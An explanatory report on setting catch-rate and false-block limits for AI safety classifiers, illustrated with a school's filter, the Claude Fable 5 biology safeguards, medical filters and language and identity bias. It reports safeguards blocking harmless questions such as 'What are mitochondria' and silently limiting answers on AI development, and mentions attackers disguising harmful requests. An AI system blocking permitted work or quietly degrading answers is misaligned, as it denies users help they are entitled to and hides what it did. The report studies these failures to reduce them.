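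The usual objection to caps is that the number is arbitrary and ignores the burden of complying. *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (Manski, 2019) makes a related criticism of medicine, where researchers often use hypothesis tests to choose treatments, even though the foundations of those tests have little to do with that choice. The paper proposes using statistical decision theory instead. In the school's case, the objection is that a 95% floor treats 2,970 false blocks a day and 29,700 as equally acceptable. Every floor also implies a trade-off, even if nobody has discussed it. By lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the school accepts 33 false blocks for each additional harmful message it catches.

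Defenders of caps reply that the costs of errors are often unknown. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, write that experts can't easily supply them in most applications, and that assigning them is sometimes "immoral". Few schools would want to publish how many blocked homework questions they consider as bad as one missed suicide risk. Assigning costs also gets harder as the number of categories grows. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022), which sets caps for disease categories ranked by severity, argues that practitioners find an upper limit on an error rate easier to interpret and choose than a set of costs. A supplier and a customer can also test whether a cap holds without agreeing on any costs.

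The two approaches can lead to different thresholds when harm becomes rarer. Suppose the school's harmful messages fall from 1,000 a day to 100. The range between 0.3 and 0.5 would then hold 6 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so a message there would have a 0.3% chance of being harmful. At a cost ratio of 1 to 100, flagging that range is no longer worthwhile, so cost weighting raises the threshold to 0.5 and the catch rate falls to 90%. A 95% floor keeps the threshold at 0.3, which means 333 false blocks per additional catch. Under the floor, a student in danger is as likely to be noticed in a school with few harmful messages as in one with many, but more of the other students' harmless messages are blocked than under cost weighting.

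Floors are better for a written requirement because people can check them without first settling a moral argument. Weighing the harm from each kind of error is still useful for choosing the number. If the counsellors think 33 false blocks are too many for one additional catch, the 95% floor is too high for that category, at least with the current filter.

### Turning rates into daily counts

Percentage limits are hard to judge without knowing how many messages they apply to. The number of misses allowed per day is the number of daily messages in a category times the missed-harm limit, and the number of false blocks allowed per day is the number of daily harmless messages times the false-block limit. The table shows these calculations for the school, assuming 180 school days a year.

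| Limit | Calculation | Per day | Per school year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% floor for self-harm | 50 × 10% | 5 missed | 900 |
| 95% floor for self-harm | 50 × 5% | 2.5 missed | 450 |
| 99% floor for self-harm | 50 × 1% | 0.5 missed | 90 |
| 1% false-block limit | 99,000 × 1% | 990 blocked | 178,200 |
| 0.1% false-block limit | 99,000 × 0.1% | 99 blocked | 17,820 |

A 95% floor still allows the filter to miss about 2.5 self-harm messages a day. The number of students it misses entirely may be smaller, because one student may send several such messages and the filter may catch another of them. If 10,000 students use the assistant, the 990 harmless messages blocked each day amount to about one per student every ten school days.

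The limit on false alerts can also be calculated from the number of alerts staff can handle. Suppose the counsellors can read 100 self-harm alerts a day. With a 95% floor, about 48 would be real, so they could handle at most 52 false ones from the other 99,950 messages. That means a false-alert rate for self-harm of no more than about 0.05%. A limit of 1% would send the counsellors around 1,000 false alerts a day, and they would probably stop reading them carefully.

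### What the filter adds to the model's own refusals

All the floors so far describe only the filter, but a student uses the whole system. Blocking a request prevents a harmful answer only if the main model would have answered it.

Karne's results show how much each classifier or probe adds. The 647 requests came from three public benchmarks. When they were worded indirectly, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 at least once in eight attempts and refused the other 307 every time. The last column is each catch rate multiplied by 340, the number of answered requests.

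| Classifier or probe | Catch rate on all 647 | On refused requests | On answered requests | Answered requests caught, of 340 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | about 14 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | about 88 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | about 160 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | about 187 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | about 71 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | about 75 |
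| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | about 82 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged roughly 95 requests, but the model would have refused about 80 of them anyway. Counting only the requests that the model answered also changes the ranking. All three monitors that read the model's internal numbers (the bottom three rows) had a higher overall catch rate than Qwen3Guard, but each caught fewer of the answered requests. A buyer who compared only overall catch rates would have chosen a less useful safeguard.

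The gap appeared in every harm category Karne examined. Averaged over the four text classifiers, the catch rate on refused requests was 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate on answered ones. The model answered 37% of the requests about sexual content and 69% of those about fraud. This matters for setting floors because the filter has to stop more harmful requests in categories where the model refuses fewer. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the ratios for indirect requests ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, so the effect is not always large. All the requests were single messages in English, and Karne did not report results for self-harm, so the school would need its own test.

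A simpler method is to count how many refusals came from the filter and how many from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. A blocked request never reaches the model, so the two counts can't overlap, and an evaluator can separate them in existing results. The same filter produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals, depending on what it could read. The 99% came from a test that gave the filter a plainer version of each request than it would receive in real use.

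This share still doesn't measure what the filter adds, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. To find out, testers must run the same requests without the filter. They can then calculate a system missed-harm rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Suppose that, without a filter, the model would answer 40 of 200 requests for help with bullying. Filter A catches 180 of the 200, including 20 of those 40. Filter B catches 170, including 35 of the 40. Only A meets a 90% floor for the filter, but it lets through 20 harmful answers, compared with 5 for B.

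The requirement should therefore apply its main floors to the system as a whole. This includes the floor for harmless messages, since a student whose question is refused doesn't care whether the filter or the model refused it. Self-harm at the school is different because the aim is to alert a counsellor. The model's response doesn't do that, however kind it is, so the self-harm floor has to apply to whatever triggers the alert.

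### When no classifier meets both floors

Suppose the school wants to catch 95% of harmful messages and pass 99% of harmless ones. No setting in the table above meets both floors. At 0.5 the filter catches only 90% of harmful messages, and at 0.3 it passes only 97% of harmless ones. The school then needs to try a better classifier, a second check or a different response before it considers lowering a floor.

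Retraining a classifier can reduce one kind of error and increase another. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its catch rate on new requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 98%, but it also began to flag 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data reduced this to 1.1%, with a catch rate of 89%. But the retrained classifier flagged 9% of harmless questions that contained a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining. A retrained classifier therefore has to meet every floor again, including the ones it met before.

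A second check can clear false flags. At a threshold of 0.3, the filter would send 3,930 messages a day to a stronger classifier or a person. To meet both floors, the second check would have to keep at least 950 of the 960 harmful messages and clear at least 1,980 of the 2,970 harmless ones. It can't recover the 40 harmful messages that the filter missed, so the filter has to meet the catch-rate floor on its own. Flagging a message whenever either of two classifiers flags it is less promising. In Karne's experiment, no such pair beat the best single monitor under a shared 1% limit on false blocks, and in 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance.

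The school could also make flags less disruptive by blocking messages that score 0.5 or more and sending those between 0.3 and 0.5 to a teacher while the assistant answers as usual. It would still block 990 harmless messages a day, and a teacher would review another 1,980. This works for insults, where a delayed review does little damage, but not for instructions that a student could use at once. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, also leaves the user with an answer.

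The operator can also change who has access. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted people and organisations. A school might unlock questions about sexual health for a class whose teacher has requested it. This exempts a group of harmless messages from the filter without changing the threshold for everyone else.

If none of this is enough, someone has to decide which floor to lower. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a decision. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cyber safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. At the school, the head and the counsellors should decide, using the daily counts. Lowering the self-harm floor from 95% to 90% would allow five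 missed messages a day instead of 2.5. Keeping it at 95% with the present filter could mean blocking 2,970 harmless messages a day instead of 990.

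## What false blocks cost and how to limit them

False blocks affect some of a school's students more than others. Almost any threshold will let through a request for help with fractions, because it looks nothing like a message from a student in crisis. Messages that resemble harmful ones, such as an essay about a character's suicide or a question from a health class, are much more likely to be blocked. A student whose message is blocked doesn't get an answer and may also stop asking about that subject.

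### Testing on harmless messages close to the harm

The overall pass rate can hide this, as in the example of the sex education class, and a random sample can easily miss it. Suppose 200 of the school's 99,000 harmless messages a day come from classes reading *Romeo and Juliet*, and the filter blocks them all. A tester who drew 1,000 harmless messages at random would expect only about two from those classes. The school therefore also needs a pass rate for each harm category, measured on harmless messages that are close to that category.

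Over-refusal test sets measure how often a filter blocks safe prompts. XSTest, an early and widely used one, pairs safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with questions that really are unsafe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, which has 580 prompts of 12 types. Each type contains 25 or 35 safe prompts with risky wording and 20 unsafe ones. For some types, the researchers made the unsafe prompts by removing or changing whatever made the safe ones safe, much as replacing "balloon" with "building" makes "How do I blow up a balloon?" dangerous. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a filter that let everything through would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

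Separate results for each type show which kinds of wording cause false blocks, but each type has only 25 prompts, so a single false block changes its rate by four percentage points. The same researchers built a second set for multi-turn conversations.

A classifier can block a harmless message because its wording sounds alarming or because of its topic alone. The school's test set for self-harm should include both kinds of message, such as "this homework is killing me" and "how common is depression among teenagers?" Staff could collect examples from real messages, but they should choose them by topic rather than from the list of past false blocks, because the current filter would score zero on a set made only of its own mistakes and almost any replacement would look better.

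### The biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Both statements can be true if few sessions involve those subjects. The 5% figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of messages, so it isn't a false-block rate. If every message had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of 20-message sessions would contain at least one fallback.

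Anthropic blocked so much biology on purpose because it was no longer certain that its earlier classifiers, which covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, were enough. One reason was a test of Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. It outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic later explained that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The choice benefited people who used the model for other subjects, but most of the harm fell on people with harmless biology questions.

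Users soon complained. Silicon Canals reported that in tests by The Verge and Business Insider, the system rerouted the question "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines. A disease researcher also reported that the classifiers flagged sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the start, even when the researcher had typed only "Hello". The classifiers read files as well as messages, so other material in those sessions may have triggered the flags.

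*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a false block on a programming task. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used tool for analysing RNA data, and asked Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Older Claude models had helped Patro with similar rewrites. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users had sessions stop partway through a task.

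*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, measured false blocks on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of academic exam questions. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of the 120, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true block rates reasonably consistent with each result if the 15 questions were a random sample of the subject.

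| Subject | Blocked, of 15 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 | 0–22% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0–22% |

Fifteen questions are enough to reveal a severe problem, because a classifier that blocked one in ten high-school biology questions would practically never block all 15. The result also fits Anthropic's account that the classifier blocked almost all biology. One of the blocked questions asked about natural selection in giraffes, and a test set built around alarming words would have left out a question like that.

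But these samples are too small to rank the subjects reliably. The testers emphasised that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were the same. Finding no false blocks in a subject also doesn't prove that there are none. A classifier that blocked 10% of computer security questions would let all 15 through about 21% of the time. The testers took the first questions in each subject instead of a random sample, so the real uncertainty may be greater than the intervals show.

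The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. It would have been 100% with only high-school biology and 0% with only mathematics. The figure also counts every virology block as an error, although Anthropic intends to block virology. A multiple-choice exam question is probably harmless, but Anthropic's rules may still cover it. A tester has to decide whether to judge each block by the danger of the question or by the operator's policy.

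The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company gave feedback on them. Fable 5 now answers questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork far more often. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

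The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests. Fallbacks fall by 85% whether those 150 include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10, but in the second case the new classifier misses half of the dangerous requests that the old one caught. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a catch rate. The 85% figure also doesn't give the new false-block rate, because some of the remaining fallbacks are intended. An operator that announces such a change should report the false-block and missed-harm rates of both classifiers on the same labelled requests.

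### Setting a budget for refusals

Another group of Anthropic's classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, shows how an operator can limit false blocks from the start. They learn from artificial examples based on written rules, and they guard against attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version refused 3,800 of every million real queries (0.38%), and the final system from Cunningham and colleagues refused 500 (0.05%).

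Part of that drop may have come from changes other than the new design. The same team's own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the new system's refusal rate was about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed the least compute and was the hardest to break.

Cunningham and colleagues compared most of their classifiers at the same refusal rate, so that none could look safer simply by blocking more. For each of these, they chose the threshold at which it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and then measured how well it resisted attacks.

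How well a budget limits false blocks depends on the traffic used to set it. The older design and the exchange classifier both had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat traffic, but refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. They guarded different models, so the difference between them may come from the users as well as the classifiers. Classifiers with the same budget can also differ in how often they flag harmless requests on topics close to the harmful ones. When the researchers compared a probe with separate classifiers, all set to 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. A biology student would therefore have been worse off with the probe, even though it flagged no more of the average traffic.

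A refusal budget limits the flag rate, which includes correct flags. With a base rate π, a catch rate c and a false-block rate f:

flag rate = πc + (1 − π)f

The false-block rate can be no higher than the flag rate divided by 1 − π, the share of queries that are harmless. If harmful queries are rare, a filter with a flag rate of 0.05% blocks at most about 0.05% of harmless queries. If half the flags are correct, the false-block rate is about 0.025%. To estimate the share of flags that are correct, someone has to read and label a sample of the flagged queries.

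That limit applies to harmless traffic as a whole, so false blocks can still be concentrated in one subject. Suppose that 1% of all queries are harmless questions about sensitive areas of science, and that every flag falls on one of them. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the filter would block 5% of those questions. The school could set one limit for ordinary traffic and a separate one for harmless messages close to each harm category.

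### When a block replaces a safe answer

Medical questions are hard to filter because the same facts can help a nurse or a poisoner. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, divided equally among ten categories such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. It also tested them on 1,000 harmless questions from American medical licensing exams. The last two columns apply the same rates to 10,000 medical questions, 100 of them dangerous.

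| Filter | Dangerous questions caught, of 1,100 | Harmless questions blocked, of 1,000 | Caught, of 100 | Falsely blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) | 99 | 733 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) | 97 | 376 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) | 95 | 525 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) | 46 | 20 |

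OpenAI's service missed more than half of the dangerous questions but blocked almost no harmless ones. Llama Guard caught nearly all the dangerous questions, but about seven in eight of its flags would be false in this mix of questions. The researchers tested each filter at a single setting, so a different threshold might narrow the gap.

Some of the figures are uncertain. The catch rates above come from the counts, because the percentages printed for Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma are higher than their counts imply. An appendix also gives lower false-block rates for three of the filters, including 1.3% for ShieldGemma, so Granite Guardian has fewer false blocks than ShieldGemma in one set of figures and more in the other. The difference between OpenAI's service and Llama Guard is large enough to hold despite these inconsistencies.

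Li and colleagues also tested how the filters affected answers to the dangerous questions. They placed three filters in front of several models and used a language model to score each reply. A reply scored well on "safe helpfulness" if it left out dangerous details and still offered useful guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness and gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. With Llama Guard in front of it, unsafe answers fell to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3. The filter prevented about 16 unsafe answers, but it also replaced around a thousand mostly safe and useful ones with a standard refusal.

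With OpenAI's service, the same model's safe helpfulness fell from 96.2 to 50.8 because the filter blocked hundreds of questions that the model already handled well. The rate of unsafe answers stayed at 1.6%. But Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 38.9% of the questions on its own. Llama Guard reduced that to 0.1%, or about 430 fewer unsafe answers, so the same filter can be worth its false blocks with one model and not with another.

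A pass rate wouldn't show this loss, because every question in this part of the test was dangerous. The score also fell partly because the refusal was a bare rejection, which earned no credit for helpfulness. An operator could write a better message, with a helpline number or advice to contact a poison centre. That message may matter more than the block itself to a student who asks about an overdose.

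### Comparing the remedies

A **second-stage classifier** can remove a false block before the user notices it. In the final system from Cunningham and colleagues, the probe's score counts for 55% of the decision on an escalated exchange and the stronger classifier's score for 45%. The combination worked well partly because the two tended to make different mistakes. On a set of about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either score alone, at the same allowed refusal rate. But a second classifier trained on the same rules will repeat any error in them. If the rules block almost all biology, a more accurate classifier will more consistently block harmless questions, such as one about giraffes.

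**Narrower policy text** deals with that problem, as Anthropic's August update did, but each exception could give attackers a new way to hide harmful requests. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If the school exempts questions about novels from its self-harm filter, a student in danger might write about a "character" who feels the same way. Testers should therefore include disguised harmful messages when they measure the catch rate after each change.

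**Fallback** to a weaker model leaves the number of false blocks unchanged but reduces the harm from each one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, scored Fable 5 in two ways. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score across many kinds of task fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so here too the large drop on one set of questions barely showed in the average.

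Fallback helps only if it is available and users can see when it happens. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, but developers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned fallback on. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, where it was easy to overlook. Fable 5 also limited the quality of its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. Without a notice, users can't tell a false block from a poor answer, and they have no reason to complain. Even a visible fallback may not be enough for professionals who need the stronger model, and verified access is a better remedy for them.

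**Human review** can correct mistakes that both classifiers make, but it takes time. At 30 seconds per message, a teacher would need almost 16 hours to review the 1,890 messages that the school's filter flags each day. The school could review only the categories where a delay does little damage, or it could review a random sample. A sample of 100 flagged messages would take 50 minutes and give a rough estimate of how many flags are false. Reviewers need access to the messages, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and some organisations that test AI models withheld their private questions as a result.

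**Appeals** take less staff time because staff only review the blocks that users dispute. If students appealed 5% of the school's 990 daily false blocks, staff would read about 50 appeals a day, plus any appeals against correct blocks. The answer may still come too late for the lesson. Appeals are also a poor measure of the false-block rate, because a student with a question about sexual health may be too embarrassed to dispute a block. The school would still need to test the filter on harmless messages about a topic, even if no students appealed blocks on it.

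## Setting floors for different user groups

A floor for one harm category applies to the average catch rate across everyone who sends that kind of message, so a filter can meet it and still miss many of a small group's messages. Suppose the school sets a 95% floor for self-harm, and students send 1,000 self-harm messages, 900 in English and 100 in Arabic. If the filter catches 882 of the English messages (98%) and 68 of the Arabic ones (68%), it catches 950 in total and meets the floor, but it misses almost a third of the Arabic messages.

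False blocks can also fall mostly on one group, just as they can on one subject. If 5% of the school's harmless messages were in a dialect and the filter blocked 10% of those dialect messages, they would make up half of the 990 daily false blocks.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) tested their own classifier, which reads AI answers, on 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. About 284 of the answers in each language were harmful. The classifier caught 92.5% of these on average, which would meet a 90% floor, but only 88.0% in Thai and 77.8% in Hindi. It also flagged 12.8% of harmless answers in Hindi, compared with 4.7% in English, so Hindi speakers would get less protection and more false blocks.

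Similar gaps can affect people who write in a dialect or mention their own identity, children, and professionals whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

### Early findings on dialect and identity

Researchers first found these gaps in toxicity classifiers, which websites used to moderate comments. Dixon and colleagues (2018) showed that a word for a group of people, such as "gay", can become a false signal of toxicity if it appears too often in abusive training examples, and they measured the effect with artificial sentences. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

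Borkan and colleagues (2019) used real online comments, labelled by the identities they mentioned, and calculated several AUROCs for each group. One compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value means the classifier often gives the harmless comments higher scores than the toxic ones.

More recent tests have found similar bias. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Ghimire argues that the threshold causes more of the harm than the score, because an operator who applies one threshold to everyone turns a difference in scores into unequal blocking. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 60% of tweets in African American English and 25% of those in general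 American English. African American annotators who use the dialect had labelled the tweets written in it, so the gap is unlikely to come from outsiders misunderstanding them.

### Error rates by language

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both errors for five openly available systems in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test messages. The harmful ones, 138 to 145 per language, were hateful statements without slurs or insults. The harmless ones looked like hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to oppose it. The table shows some results for Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen, a moderation model separate from the PolyGuard benchmark described earlier.

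| Language | Harmless messages tested | Qwen3Guard-8B false-block rate | Qwen3Guard-8B missed-harm rate | PolyGuard-Qwen false-block rate | PolyGuard-Qwen missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 973 | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 419 | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 419 | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 882 | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (in Latin letters) | 418 | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

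Both classifiers missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also had their lowest false-block rates in Hindi, so a report that covered only false blocks would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. PolyGuard-Qwen's false-block rate was higher in Arabic than in any of the other 10 languages, and its missed-harm rate in Arabic was almost three times that of any other language except Hindi.

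A larger model didn't close the gap between English and Arabic. The smallest Qwen3Guard model missed 15.0% of the hateful messages in English and 49.7% in Arabic. The 8B version missed fewer in English but more in Arabic. The 8B version's AUROC was 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, though native speakers could classify most of the same messages correctly.

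These false-block rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary messages. The developers built both classifiers to judge requests to AI systems, not hate speech. The test used only about 20 templates per language for the hateful messages, which makes the rates less precise. Even so, Qwen3Guard-8B had a 55-point gap between English and Arabic, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst languages, excluding Hindi. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops harm-detection systems, but they didn't test its products.

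Other tests have found smaller gaps. In *SEALGuard* (2025), Llama Guard caught 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in Southeast Asian languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human judgements of the answers, found that safeguards in other languages were usually only slightly weaker than in English, though this varied by type of harm. The classifier that Lenin and colleagues tested did almost as well in Arabic as in English, missing 7.4% of harmful answers and flagging 6.2% of harmless ones. Much of their test set consists of translations, which may be easier to classify than what people actually write. A school can't assume that its filter will work well or badly in a particular language, so it has to test the filter in the languages its students use.

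Measuring a classifier's catch rate for a user group requires checking messages it didn't flag. *Bielik Guard* (2026) found false-positive rates of 16–17% for multilingual classifiers on real Polish traffic. It couldn't report catch rates because the only labelled texts were those that at least one classifier had flagged.

### Recognising harm but not refusing

A main model may also refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. In the ten languages with the most text on the web, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts on average. In the six with the least, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba, they refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones.

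The researchers tested whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. They found that the models often answered even though they had internal information about the harm. To measure this information, they recorded the numbers each model computed internally for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten well-resourced languages, and used the difference between the two averages as a scale of harmfulness. On this scale, harmful prompts in the other languages still usually scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages scored lower than those in the well-resourced ones, so fewer reached the range where the models refuse.

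This suggests a remedy that takes relatively little effort. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal numbers and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They then pushed the model towards refusing when the classifier flagged a prompt, and away from refusing when it didn't. Refusals of harmful prompts in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

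The remedy didn't fix every failure. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labeled 94% as harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly flagged 68%. Llama did worse than before unless the classifier had examples in the target language.

The results describe refusals by main models, so they may not apply to separate safety classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues found near-random scores in Arabic and Hindi, which look more like a failure to recognise harm, although they deliberately chose confusing harmless messages. As with a failing category, the school can compare the scores of harmful and harmless Arabic messages to tell whether it needs a lower threshold or a better classifier for Arabic.

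### Identity, age and profession

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three safety classifiers on sentences from the web. In a set of 47,031 sentences, Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. In a second set of 70,925 sentences, Llama Guard 3 flagged 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men.

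These rates count all flagged sentences, including those that were really harmful, so they are not false-block rates. Other filters had already selected the sentences as possibly offensive or sexual, and the share that was really harmful may have differed between groups. Two students who read a subset of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of the text that the classifiers flagged, which suggests that many flags were false. But the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were judging whether to remove text from training data, not whether to block a message.

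Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives examples of both errors. Two general-purpose models acting as moderators flagged a harmless statement that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. Another model let through a statement that disabled children should not attend public schools. Hu doesn't report error rates by group, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Because both errors occur, a test for an identity group should include harmless messages from people who mention that identity and abuse aimed at the group. The school can write these messages without knowing any student's identity.

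When children are involved, the right label can depend on who is writing and to whom. A question about how much vodka causes a hangover may be harmless from an adult but call for a response if an 11-year-old asks it. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat. It may be grooming if an unknown adult sends it, but harmless if an older sibling is planning a surprise. They know of no public grooming dataset in any language that includes such pairs, so a supplier can't cite a standard test of how well its filter tells them apart.

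Professionals have a similar problem. Lenin and colleagues mention nurses who ask about overdose thresholds and security engineers who ask how an attack works so they can prevent it. A classifier that reads only the message can't distinguish these professionals from people with bad intentions who use the same words. The biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 affected many researchers for this reason.

### Equal error rates or a common floor

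Fairness researchers often ask for equal error rates instead of a minimum standard. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, describe two common criteria. Equalised odds requires both error rates to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires equal error rates only among people who should get the favourable outcome. In lending, for example, qualified applicants from every group should have the same chance of being wrongly rejected. Because exact equality is impractical, designers usually allow a small difference, ε.

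For a student with a harmless question, the favourable outcome is an answer, so equal opportunity means equal false-block rates. For a student in danger, it is that somebody notices, so equal opportunity means equal catch rates. A requirement should therefore name the rate it wants to equalise. If f is the false-block rate, m is the missed-harm rate, and a and b are two groups, the criteria for a filter are:

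equal opportunity for harmless messages: |f_a − f_b| ≤ ε

equalised odds: |f_a − f_b| ≤ ε and |m_a − m_b| ≤ ε

common floors: m ≤ M and f ≤ F in each group

M and F are the highest missed-harm and false-block rates that the requirement allows.

An operator can make catch rates equal by making the filter worse for the group it serves better. Suppose the filter catches 96% of self-harm messages in English and 80% in Arabic, and the school wants it to catch at least 90% in both. The table shows what could happen to the 900 English and 100 Arabic messages.

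| Situation | English catch rate | Arabic catch rate | Messages missed, of 1,000 | Equal rates? | Meets 90% floor for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 96% | 80% | 56 | No | No |
| English made worse | 80% | 80% | 200 | Yes | No |
| Arabic improved to the floor | 96% | 90% | 46 | No | Yes |
| Arabic improved to match English | 96% | 96% | 40 | Yes | Yes |

Making the filter worse in English would satisfy a rule requiring equal catch rates, but 144 more messages would go unnoticed and no Arabic speaker would be better off. The school can meet the floor only by raising the catch rate in Arabic.

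A floor still allows some inequality. If the filter caught 99% of harmful English messages and 90% of harmful Arabic ones, it would miss harmful Arabic messages ten times as often. The school could also let the English catch rate fall from 96% to 90% without breaking the rule. It can prevent this by also requiring that no group's rate fall below its current level, and by publishing the gap between groups.

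Small gaps between groups may be due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and a tester has 100 messages in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Each combination of group and category also needs its own labelled examples, so the school can't set a separate floor for every possible group.

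### What the impossibility results rule out

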